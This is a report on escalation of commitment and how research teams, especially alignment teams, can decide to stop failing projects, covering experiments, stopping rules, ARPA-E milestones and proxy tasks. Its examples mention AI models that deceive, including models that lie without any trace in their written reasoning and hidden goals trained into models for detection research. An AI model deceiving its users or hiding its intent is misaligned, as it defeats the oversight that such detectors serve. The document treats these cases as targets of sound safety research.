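Self-affirmation may help if people persist to protect their self-image. Sivanathan, Molden and colleagues tested it in *The promise and peril of self-affirmation in de-escalation of commitment* (2008), using Staw's investment task. In one experiment, 38 students ranked six kinds of value, such as religious, social and aesthetic. They then chose a division to fund and learned that it had done badly. Before dividing another $20 million, each student answered ten questions about either their most or least important value.

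Students who had reflected on their most important value gave the failing division $8.6 million on average, and those who had reflected on their least important value gave it $12.6 million. The difference was large (d = 0.94), but each group had only about 20 students. A third group, which had inherited the failing decision, gave $10.2 million. So reflecting on an important value for a few minutes seemed to remove the extra investment that came with personal responsibility.

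In a separate experiment with 80 students, some completed a questionnaire about their self-esteem after the bad news. Those with high self-esteem gave the failing division $9.3 million, compared with $11.5 million for those with low self-esteem and $11.9 million for students who skipped the questionnaire. The experiment could not randomly assign self-esteem, so other differences between the students could explain this result. The result also suggests that generally inviting people to think about themselves may do little for those who most need help.

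The wrong kind of affirmation increased escalation. In the team's third experiment, 84 students played managers whose chosen job candidate had performed poorly. Those who received false feedback praising their creativity committed fewer resources to the employee, while those praised for their decision-making ability committed more. Sivanathan and colleagues argue that the second kind of praise drew attention to the ability that the failure had called into question.

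The difference between helpful and harmful praise may be small. When 23 other students rated how relevant various traits were to the hiring task, decision-making competence scored 6.3 and creativity 5.5, so they considered both quite relevant. A supervisor who tells a disappointed researcher that they have excellent research judgement may therefore be encouraging them to continue. Reflecting on friendship or music would be safer. But for some alignment researchers, the most important value is protecting people from dangerous AI, and a failing project may threaten that value. The exercise could then backfire even if they followed the instructions.

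Self-affirmation also has little to correct if responsibility has little influence on people's decisions, and later researchers have had trouble reproducing that influence. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* only partly supported Staw's result on responsibility, and the larger Polish study did not find it.

Another approach tries to shift people's attention from losses to growth and advancement. Psychologists usually do this by asking people to write about their hopes and ambitions. Daniel Molden and Chin Ming Hui reported in 2011 that this frame of mind reduced commitment to failing decisions. They expected people in it to worry less about recovering a loss and notice more alternatives, and so feel less need to justify the original choice. A researcher might write about what they want to discover over the next two years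 before rereading the current project's results.

Thinking about gains may not suit everyone. In the experiments with product managers described earlier, those who focused strongly on gains were more afraid of regretting a decision to stop if they had previously quit a project too early. A researcher who still regrets abandoning an idea could respond to thoughts of future success by holding on to their current one.

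Brief exercises can also fail to induce the intended state of mind. In *Construal level theory and escalation of commitment*, Benschop, Nuijten and colleagues used a common exercise intended to change how abstractly people think, but measured no significant change. This null result provides little evidence about whether abstract thinking affects escalation, but it is a reason to be cautious about any exercise that only one team has shown to work.

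### Planning and describing the decision to stop

People often intend to reconsider a project if it goes badly, but fail to notice when the time comes. An if-then plan ties the intention to a specific event. A researcher might write, "If my detector loses to the linear probe on two new datasets, then I will spend the next morning listing other projects." In laboratory tasks, Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) found that such plans helped people disengage from a failing strategy.

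The event that triggers an if-then plan has to be easy to recognise. "If the method isn't working" is a poor trigger because the researcher has to decide when that has happened, and an attached researcher will decide late. A laboratory task usually gives clear feedback within minutes, whereas an alignment project may produce months of mixed results. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether people act on a clear signal than of whether they will find one. An if-then plan works like a written stopping rule, but it is private, so nobody else will notice if the researcher ignores it.

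How a researcher describes the choice to continue or stop may matter too. Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, started from the observation that bad news makes people want to act. If continuing looks like acting and stopping looks like doing nothing, people may continue for that reason alone.

Four experiments with 776 students and online participants used a version of Arkes and Blumer's aircraft problem, in which a company had spent half of its $10 million budget when a rival released a better product. In one version, participants could "take action" to authorise more money, or take no action and let the project end. In the other, the project would continue unless they took action to stop it. Participants were more willing to continue when continuing required action, with an average effect of d = 0.37 (95% confidence interval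 0.21 to 0.53).

The figure of 0.37 overstates what a researcher would gain by describing stopping as an action, because it compares two opposite descriptions. Two of the experiments also included a neutral version. The table gives the average willingness to continue, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the last experiment, participants answered twice, the second time after imagining how they would feel about success and failure.

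| Description | Third experiment | Fourth experiment, first answer | Fourth experiment, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing is the action | 49.5 | 54.0 | 54.3 |
| Neutral | 41.8 | 42.4 | 46.8 |
| Stopping is the action | 38.9 | 46.5 | 44.0 |

Describing stopping as an action did not reliably reduce escalation compared with the neutral description, and average escalation was higher on one of the three answers. Most people who read the neutral version already thought that ending the project would require an action. The useful advice is therefore to avoid making continuation sound like the only active choice. For example, a researcher could replace "I could try a new loss function or give up" with "I could try a new loss function or start the comparison study."

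Feldman and Wong changed the funding arrangement as well as the wording. When continuing was the action, the company released its budget in stages and the project would end by default. When stopping was the action, the company had already approved the whole budget. Perhaps surprisingly, people were more willing to continue the project when it would end by default. However, they had to answer straight away, whereas a busy researcher may let a project run for months without deciding whether to continue. Feldman and Wong used only one scenario and call for tests with other scenarios and in real life.

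### Advice from researchers

In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of Anthropic, lists attachment to one research direction and sunk costs among the common failures of research judgement. Olah observes that researchers often start on a problem more by circumstance than by deliberate choice, then find it hard to move on. Olah suggests setting aside a week or two to read new work, talk to other people, and list the most promising alternative directions. The researcher then asks what they would want to work on if they were starting from scratch, and repeats the exercise every one to two years as needed.

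Nobody appears to have tested this exercise. Olah calls the note rough, warns that its advice may not hold up to further thought, and says only that doing some things like this seems to have helped. One step, listing alternatives, does have experimental support. With a week or two, the researcher can also investigate those alternatives, which the students who wrote five to ten sentences could not do.

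A two-week review takes about 4% of a year, so the time is not a serious objection. If a successful review saves six months of work on a poor project, reviews save more time than they take as long as more than about one in thirteen succeeds. Monthly reviews would be much harder to justify, and would give the researcher many more chances to abandon a good project after a bad week.

Olah's question about starting from scratch is a better test of a research direction than of a half-finished project. In the earlier four-stage example of a detector for deceptive answers, someone starting from scratch would reject the project, but finishing it was the right choice once the first stage had succeeded. A researcher who took the question literally could therefore throw away useful work. For a project already under way, a better test is what an imaginary colleague who inherited everything would do.

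*Research Taste Exercises* also passes on Rachel Prudden's suggestion that researchers imagine another group has published the paper they have in mind, and ask themselves whether they would be excited to read it. This might help with the completion effect, because it separates the value of the result from the satisfaction of finishing the project. It doesn't address the chance of success, so it can correct only part of the decision. The exercise takes a minute but has not been tested.

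Other people's opinions can mislead researchers. In the discussion that Olah collected, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy said that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism by respected mentors, and that his best work was often what everyone had dismissed. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since researchers who ignored good criticism and failed are less likely to give such advice. Asking a mentor to rate one's ideas from 1 to 10, another of Olah's exercises, is still an easy way to get information if the researcher then discusses the disagreements.

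The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda suggests more frequent checks in *How I Think About My Research Process*. While exploring a new topic, researchers should often ask, "am I getting enough information per unit time?" Once they have a hypothesis, they should ask what they are learning and whether it is relevant. Using different questions for the two stages protects against quitting too early, because researchers who are still exploring needn't treat the lack of a clear hypothesis as a failure. Nanda has supervised more than twenty papers but presents the advice as personal experience. A researcher in the "almost working" trap could answer these questions favourably, since each small fix teaches them something about the method.

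A premortem is meant to bring out doubts that people haven't expressed. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and each member writes down reasons why. The members then share their reasons and use them to improve the plan. A team building the detector might write that the tool had learned to recognise long answers instead of deceptive ones, or that another group had published a simpler one. The team could run checks for both problems that week.

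A premortem treats the project's failure as a fact, which gives people permission to criticise a plan that their colleagues like. In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins reported that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it did. That may help an overconfident team, but lower confidence isn't necessarily better judgement, since a vivid account of failure could also lower confidence in a sound project. A premortem also focuses on the current plan, so it won't reveal the opportunity cost unless the team lists alternatives.

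Research training programmes could test these practices. A programme might randomly assign half of its fellows to do Olah's exercise and ask the others to spend the same time on their projects as usual. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.4, it would need about 100 fellows in each group, which would probably take several programmes or several years. Experienced researchers who didn't know which fellows had done the exercise could judge each decision to continue or stop on the evidence available when the fellow made it. Only counting how many fellows stopped would not be enough, because an exercise that made everyone quit would look like a success.

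## Stopping rules, outside reviewers and staged funding

Those exercises all leave the decision with the person attached to the project. A laboratory or funder can instead change who decides, when they decide, and by what standard. The table uses the same scale to grade the evidence for these practices.

| Practice | Level of evidence | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training people to test their assumptions | Tested in the field | The people were company founders, not researchers |
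| Stopping rule set by someone else | One or a few experiments | The product was imaginary |
| Stopping rule written by the decision-maker | One or a few experiments | A second team found little benefit |
| Handing the decision to someone new | One or a few experiments | Results from real organisations are mixed |
| Judging people by how they decide | One or a few experiments | Another team failed to replicate it |
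| Outside advice to stop | Untested | No comparison with people who received no advice |
| Milestones and staged funding | Untested | No comparison with ordinary grants |
| Two-week limit, then a proxy task | Untested | It rests on one team's experience |

### Rules set in advance

A stopping rule is a condition, written down in advance, under which a project will end or face a review. Simonson and Staw (1992) tried a simple version in *Deescalation strategies*, which compared six ways of getting people to invest less after bad news. Pala, Vriens and Vennix summarise the results in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*. People invested less if they had set minimum targets and accepted that missing them would mean a change of policy. They also invested less if the experimenters had reduced their need to justify themselves, or had told them that others would judge how they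 made the decision. They invested more if told that others would judge the outcome of their first investment. Asking them to list the advantages and disadvantages of each option didn't help.

Simonson and Staw suggested that people may need someone to point them to the right part of a decision. Telling them to be thorough doesn't do that, and someone attached to a project can be thorough about the reasons for continuing it. A minimum target defines what counts as failure before the results are in.

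Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, had less success with stopping rules that people wrote for themselves. They gave senior executives a new product that was failing after launch, and found a strong bias towards keeping it on the market. They then tried five remedies. Two emphasised information, either about what could go wrong or about the opportunity cost of continuing. In another two, the executives committed at launch to a stopping rule that they were given or had written themselves. The fifth gave the later decision to someone who had not made the first one.

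The rule the executives were given and the new decision-maker worked best. Better information made little difference, as did the rules executives set themselves, which they could ignore or reinterpret once the bad results came in. Simonson and Staw's participants had also set their own targets, so the two studies conflict. The studies differed in their participants, products and procedures, and nobody has established which difference mattered. Until then, a laboratory would be safer relying on a rule that the project's leader can't rewrite.

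Suppose a researcher's rule is to stop work on a detector for deceptive answers if it isn't clearly better than a simple probe by June. In June, the detector beats the probe on two datasets and loses on three. The researcher can then decide, perhaps sincerely, that the two are more realistic. A measure fixed in advance, such as the average over all five, would prevent this. But the researcher could still decide that the rule no longer applies, perhaps because a better model has come out, and only another person can prevent that. That person also needs the fixed measure, because otherwise they have to rely on the researcher's account of how the project is going.

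Pala and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the executives, who distorted information to justify staying committed. The remedies that worked made the decision depend less on how the executives read the evidence. Executives who believed they could control the uncertainties also remained prone to escalate. Researchers may be especially likely to believe this, since they design the next experiment themselves and can usually think of a change that might fix the last one.

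Pala and colleagues object that a rule fixed in advance gets in the way of working out why a project is failing, and they tested an alternative that encourages such diagnosis. Business students backed a supermarket's discount strategy and then learned that it was doing badly. Those given no further help invested an average of €624,000 out of a possible €1 million. The average was €489,000 for those given a list of important factors in the business, and €433,000 for those given a diagram of how the factors affect one another. The overall difference between the three groups just missed statistical significance, so this is only weak evidence that the right information can help. A rigid rule can also end a project that is worth finishing, as mental budgets did in Heath's experiments.

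### Handing the decision to someone else

In the best-known field study of new decision-makers, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks over nine years and found that the banks set aside more money for loan losses and wrote off more bad loans after senior managers left. This is what self-justification would predict, because the new managers had not approved the loans.

New managers also have a selfish reason to write off old loans quickly. They can blame the losses on their predecessors, and their own later results will look better. A bank in trouble may also be more likely to replace its managers and to write off loans. The study is therefore good evidence that write-offs tend to follow a change of management, but weaker evidence that the new managers judged the loans more accurately.

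McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) studied a bank that monitored a loan more closely or moved it to another officer when the original loan officer classified the borrower as high risk. These safeguards seemed to limit escalation in the loans they reached. But officers became reluctant to classify borrowers as high risk when doing so would trigger the safeguards, so the safeguards missed some of the loans that most needed a second opinion.

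An alignment laboratory could easily discourage project leaders from reporting serious problems by making those who do hand over their projects. Reviewing projects on fixed dates, whatever their leaders report, removes the incentive to hide problems. The laboratory can also reassign a project without treating this as a punishment, although nobody has tested whether that makes leaders more candid.

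Dunegan and colleagues found conditional support in a working organisation for separating the first decision from later ones. They found no support for another common recommendation, reducing the risk of project failure.

### Advice from outside

An outside reviewer who can only advise has less influence. Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007) surveyed independent inventors who had submitted their ideas to an evaluation service that advised them to stop. The service's advice was a good guide to whether an invention would succeed. About a third of the inventors still kept spending money on their inventions, and more than half kept spending time on them. Inventors who were more optimistic, or who had already spent more, tended to spend more after the advice.

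Some of the inventors may have had good reason to spend the time, since people also invent for pleasure. The figures also don't show how much the advice helped, because the study had no similar group who received none. Perhaps nearly all of the inventors would have continued without it. The study does establish that many people will reject accurate advice about their own project if they are free to.

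Alignment researchers have better grounds than the inventors for rejecting advice. The inventors' evaluators judged products that either reached the market or didn't, so anyone could check the evaluators' record. A reviewer who calls an alignment method hopeless may not learn for years whether that was right, and may also prefer a rival method. As with Koehler's scientists, it is safer to ask the reviewer a narrower question that can be answered now, such as whether the comparison with the probe was fair.

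Some managers try to make reviews less threatening by promising to judge people on how they made a decision rather than on how it turned out. This follows from Simonson and Staw's findings on accountability, but those findings have not held up. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) tried to replicate *Deescalation strategies*, and FORRT's atlas, which lists no other replication, records the attempt as failed. Their first experiment, kept as close as possible to the original, didn't find the effects, so they ran a second with a stronger form of accountability. A laboratory may still want to judge people this way because it is fairer to those who were unlucky, but it shouldn't count on the policy to reduce escalation. The replication concerned accountability, so it doesn't affect the result on minimum targets.

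### Milestones and staged funding

Funders can build stopping points into a grant by releasing money in stages or by checking progress against milestones. The US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which funds risky energy technology, monitors its projects unusually closely. Its programme directors agree technical milestones with each team before work begins. Every quarter, the team assesses its own progress in writing and meets the agency's staff, who then give their own rating. According to *GOPHURRS Technical Project Management Aspects* (2024), ARPA-E's instructions for teams, a green rating means the project is on track, and yellow means it is behind but could recover. Red means it is unlikely to meet its final targets or is so far behind that recovery is difficult. The agency asks for data on each milestone and warns that its rating may differ from the team's.

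The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) includes an analysis of these ratings by Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney. The agency ended 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6%. Elsewhere, the assessment lists only 234 completed projects, which would make the share about 11%. Either way, early endings were much rarer than red ratings, which 39% of projects received at least once. All but three of the 25 projects ended early were rated red in their final quarter.

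A rule that ended projects after one red quarter would have ended many that were about to improve. After a red quarter, 29% of projects moved up to yellow and 5% to green. ARPA-E instead lets its programme directors decide whether to stop a project. The National Academies defend this on the grounds that a team may fall behind because its leader is ill, and an automatic rule would not account for that.

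But some of the improvement may not be real. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed, and the true figure is probably higher because the agency's records missed changes to existing milestones. A project can go from red to yellow because it has caught up or because someone has lowered the target. Changing a milestone can be sensible, since a team shouldn't keep chasing a target it has learned is pointless. However, the National Academies could not determine whether changes in milestones had caused the changes in ratings, so we can't tell from the ratings how often the directors' patience was justified.

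ARPA-E's experience also complicates the case for new decision-makers. Its programme directors serve for about three years, and 70% of projects had at least one change of director. Goldstein and Kearney found no significant relationship between such a change and early termination, after controlling for the type of organisation and the project's initial size and length. The banks' experience suggests that new directors would have ended more of the projects they inherited, though with only 25 terminations, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

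A later study, *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020), found that ARPA-E's staff often changed projects, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong. Projects that lost time or money produced fewer short-term research outputs than others that ended up about the same size. That would be expected if staff were cutting the weaker projects, but cuts also disrupt research, and a team that expected three years and got two may have had little ready to publish. Neither study compares ARPA-E's projects with similar ones that had ordinary grants, so the benefit of staged funding remains untested.

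The power to stop a grant reduces escalation only if the funder uses it in response to evidence about the project. In October 2025 the Department of Energy, ARPA-E's parent department, announced that it was ending 321 awards worth about $7.56 billion. CATF's *Continued uncertainty* (2026) reports that a third list of endangered awards, which the department never formally issued, included projects in Republican-controlled states and districts, unlike the two lists before it. It is therefore doubtful that the department chose the awards on the earlier lists on technical progress alone. A research team that expects such decisions has little reason to be frank about a missed milestone.

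A funder of alignment research could copy the quarterly data and the independent rating. Milestones would be harder to write, because few alignment teams have a target like a battery team's cost per unit of energy. The funder could also let a team that stops early keep its salaries while it plans another project, which would reduce the decision-maker's personal gain from continuing (b in the earlier notation). MIRI's general grant had this advantage, but no funder appears to have tested it.

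### Testing the riskiest assumption early

The best evidence for any practice in this section comes from company founders. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined four randomised trials of free business courses in Milan, Turin and London, covering 759 firms. The instructors taught the treatment and comparison groups the same tools, such as a one-page summary of a business model, customer interviews, surveys and experiments. They asked only the treatment group to use these tools as a scientist would, by explaining why their business should work, deriving hypotheses from the explanation, testing them, and revising their beliefs.

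A London founder who sold consumer electronics thought that customers know little about technology and only want to solve a particular problem. To test this, he advertised some memory cards as solutions for specific devices and others as ordinary products. The cards advertised for specific devices sold much better, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

Over the following months, 34% of all the firms abandoned their projects. The training raised the chance of abandonment by 9.8 percentage points (p = 0.001). If the groups were equal in size, about 39% of the trained founders and 29% of the others abandoned theirs. Camuffo and colleagues think the training made founders more aware of what could go wrong, and so less willing to accept an idea without good evidence.

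More quitting isn't necessarily better, and nobody knows what the abandoned ideas would have earned. But revenue grew faster on average among the trained firms, so the extra quitting did not come at the expense of the group's income. That average is sensitive to a few successful firms, because many had no revenue. The follow-up was also short, at most 16 months and only nine months in London. Still, the founders were deciding about their own companies, which makes this much stronger evidence than an experiment with an imaginary airline.

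The findings on changes of direction are less consistent. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* reports the original trial of 116 Italian start-ups, in which trained founders made more radical changes to their products or target customers. In an earlier working paper on all 759 firms, training led to fewer such changes. In the published version, trained founders were more likely to change direction once or twice, and less likely either never to change or to change more than twice. Because these results differ so much between analyses, they deserve less confidence than the finding about quitting, which appeared in all three of the newer trials.

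Alignment researchers already know how to test hypotheses, so the course might teach them less, but they don't always test the assumption on which the whole project depends. In the harder version of the earlier four-stage detector project, the final test on new models has only a 28% chance of working. Going through the stages in order costs 37 on average and returns 24, an expected loss of 13. The team might instead start by building a crude detector from fifty examples, at a cost of 5, and trying it on a new model. If that trial revealed whether the final test would succeed, and the team continued only after a good result, the project would have an expected gain of about 9. A real early test would be less reliable, so the gain would be smaller, but the order of the work can matter as much as the decision to stop.

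### Two weeks, then a proxy task

*A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, by the Google DeepMind interpretability team, recommends a time limit on exploration in projects that begin with curiosity rather than a definite problem. The team itself aims for "an aggressive two weeks". At the end, they look for a proxy task, which is an objective test they can run today to see whether the research is moving towards its real goal. If they can't find one, they move on to another approach or project.

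The limit forces a decision on a known date, which helps a researcher who would otherwise drift from one interesting observation to the next. The requirement for a proxy task then makes researchers ask whether the work could succeed or fail at something, instead of whether it is interesting. The team considers a task good if success on it would persuade the researchers that they had made progress. The task can be a prediction instead of a benchmark, for example that a particular small change to a prompt will stop a model from behaving deceptively. Another possible task is to discover a hidden goal that colleagues have trained into a model.

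The best time limit for a topic depends on how long it takes to start a new one. Suppose one topic in four is fruitful, and each week spent on a fruitful topic has a 20% chance of producing a finding. With a two-week limit, researchers abandon 64% of the fruitful topics before finding anything. If they can switch topics instantly, this limit still yields more findings than an eight-week limit, about 4.6 per hundred weeks compared with 3.0, because they spend less time on barren topics. But if each new topic needs two weeks of reading first, both limits yield about 2.3, and a four-week limit yields about 2.6.

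The team acknowledges that the ideal period varies. Jack Lindsey's project on the "assistant" character went a month or two without a clear goal before producing any findings, so a strict two-week limit might have ended it. A research fellow who is still learning the tools also needs longer than someone who has used them for years.

A more serious objection is that a proxy task can drift away from the goal. The DeepMind team raises this itself, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to optimise it. Its example is a lie detector that only catches models that state their intention, as in "I should lie now". Suppose models do this in 160 of the 200 deceptive answers in a test. The detector will score 80%. If a more careful model does it in only 20 of 200, the same detector will score 10%.

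A proxy task meant to prevent escalation can contribute to it if the proxy drifts from the real goal, because researchers whose score rises every month can cite it to anyone who suggests stopping. This resembles what happened when the same team spent 2024 improving the scores of its sparse autoencoders. The team recommends that researchers keep asking how the proxy could differ from the real goal, test on different kinds of data, and replace the proxy when it stops tracking that goal.

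A researcher who is failing at a proxy task has a motive to decide that it was a poor proxy and replace it. A useful safeguard is to let the team propose a new task but have someone outside the team decide whether to accept it. That person could also ask whether the team would have made the same complaint about the old task if the team had been succeeding at it. When no good proxy exists yet, the DeepMind team usually advises waiting for more capable models, which lets researchers work on something else without concluding that the idea was wrong.

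### A stopping rule for an alignment project

A team building a detector for deceptive answers could adopt the following rule at the start of the project:

> On 28 May 2027, our detector must catch at least 5 percentage points more deceptive answers than a linear probe, with both set to flag 1% of honest answers by mistake. A reviewer from another group will collect 1,000 deceptive and 1,000 honest answers from models we have not used, and we will not see these answers before the test. The reviewer's group will spend ten working days improving the probe. If our lead is under 5 points, or the detector isn't ready, we will stop work on this method and take two weeks to write up the result. Only the reviewer can postpone the test, once and by up to four weeks, but not because of the detector's performance.

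The measure is how many more deceptive answers the method catches than a baseline probe that someone has seriously tried to improve. The date doesn't depend on the team reporting trouble, which avoids the problem at McNamara's bank. The team's research manager should make funding after May depend on the result, since otherwise the reviewer can only give advice.

The size of the test strongly affects how often it gives the wrong result. Suppose the probe catches 80% of deceptive answers. If the test includes only 100 deceptive answers, a detector that is no better than the probe has about a 19% chance of appearing at least 5 points ahead, and one that is 8 points better has about a 28% chance of falling short of that 5-point lead. With 1,000 deceptive answers, these chances drop to about 0.3% and 3%.

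A determined team could still evade the rule. Suppose the detector catches 820 of the deceptive answers and the probe catches 800, a lead of 2 points. The team then examines the answers and argues that 120 of them are too ambiguous to count as deceptive. The probe caught 70 of these and the detector only 40. Without them, the detector has caught 780 of 880 and the probe 730, a lead of 5.7 points, and the project continues. The argument is persuasive because some of the 120 may really be ambiguous. The reviewer can prevent this by removing doubtful answers before anyone runs the detector or the probe.

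A team can also avoid its stopping rule by changing the project's goal. In April, after poor results, it might announce that it is now building a tool for exploring how models represent deception. The new goal could reflect an honest discovery, as it did when sparse autoencoders turned out to be better at finding unknown concepts than at detecting known ones. The reviewer should therefore allow the change, but only if the team writes a new rule for the new goal. The reviewer should also still run the May test so that everyone learns whether the original idea worked.

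The team could also win fairly with a detector that only detects admissions, because the unfamiliar models may make the same admissions as the familiar ones. To prevent this, the reviewer could include answers in which the model lies without any sign of it in its written reasoning, and require a separate lead on those answers. That takes more work, and someone has to establish that the model really was lying, which is the problem the detector was meant to solve.
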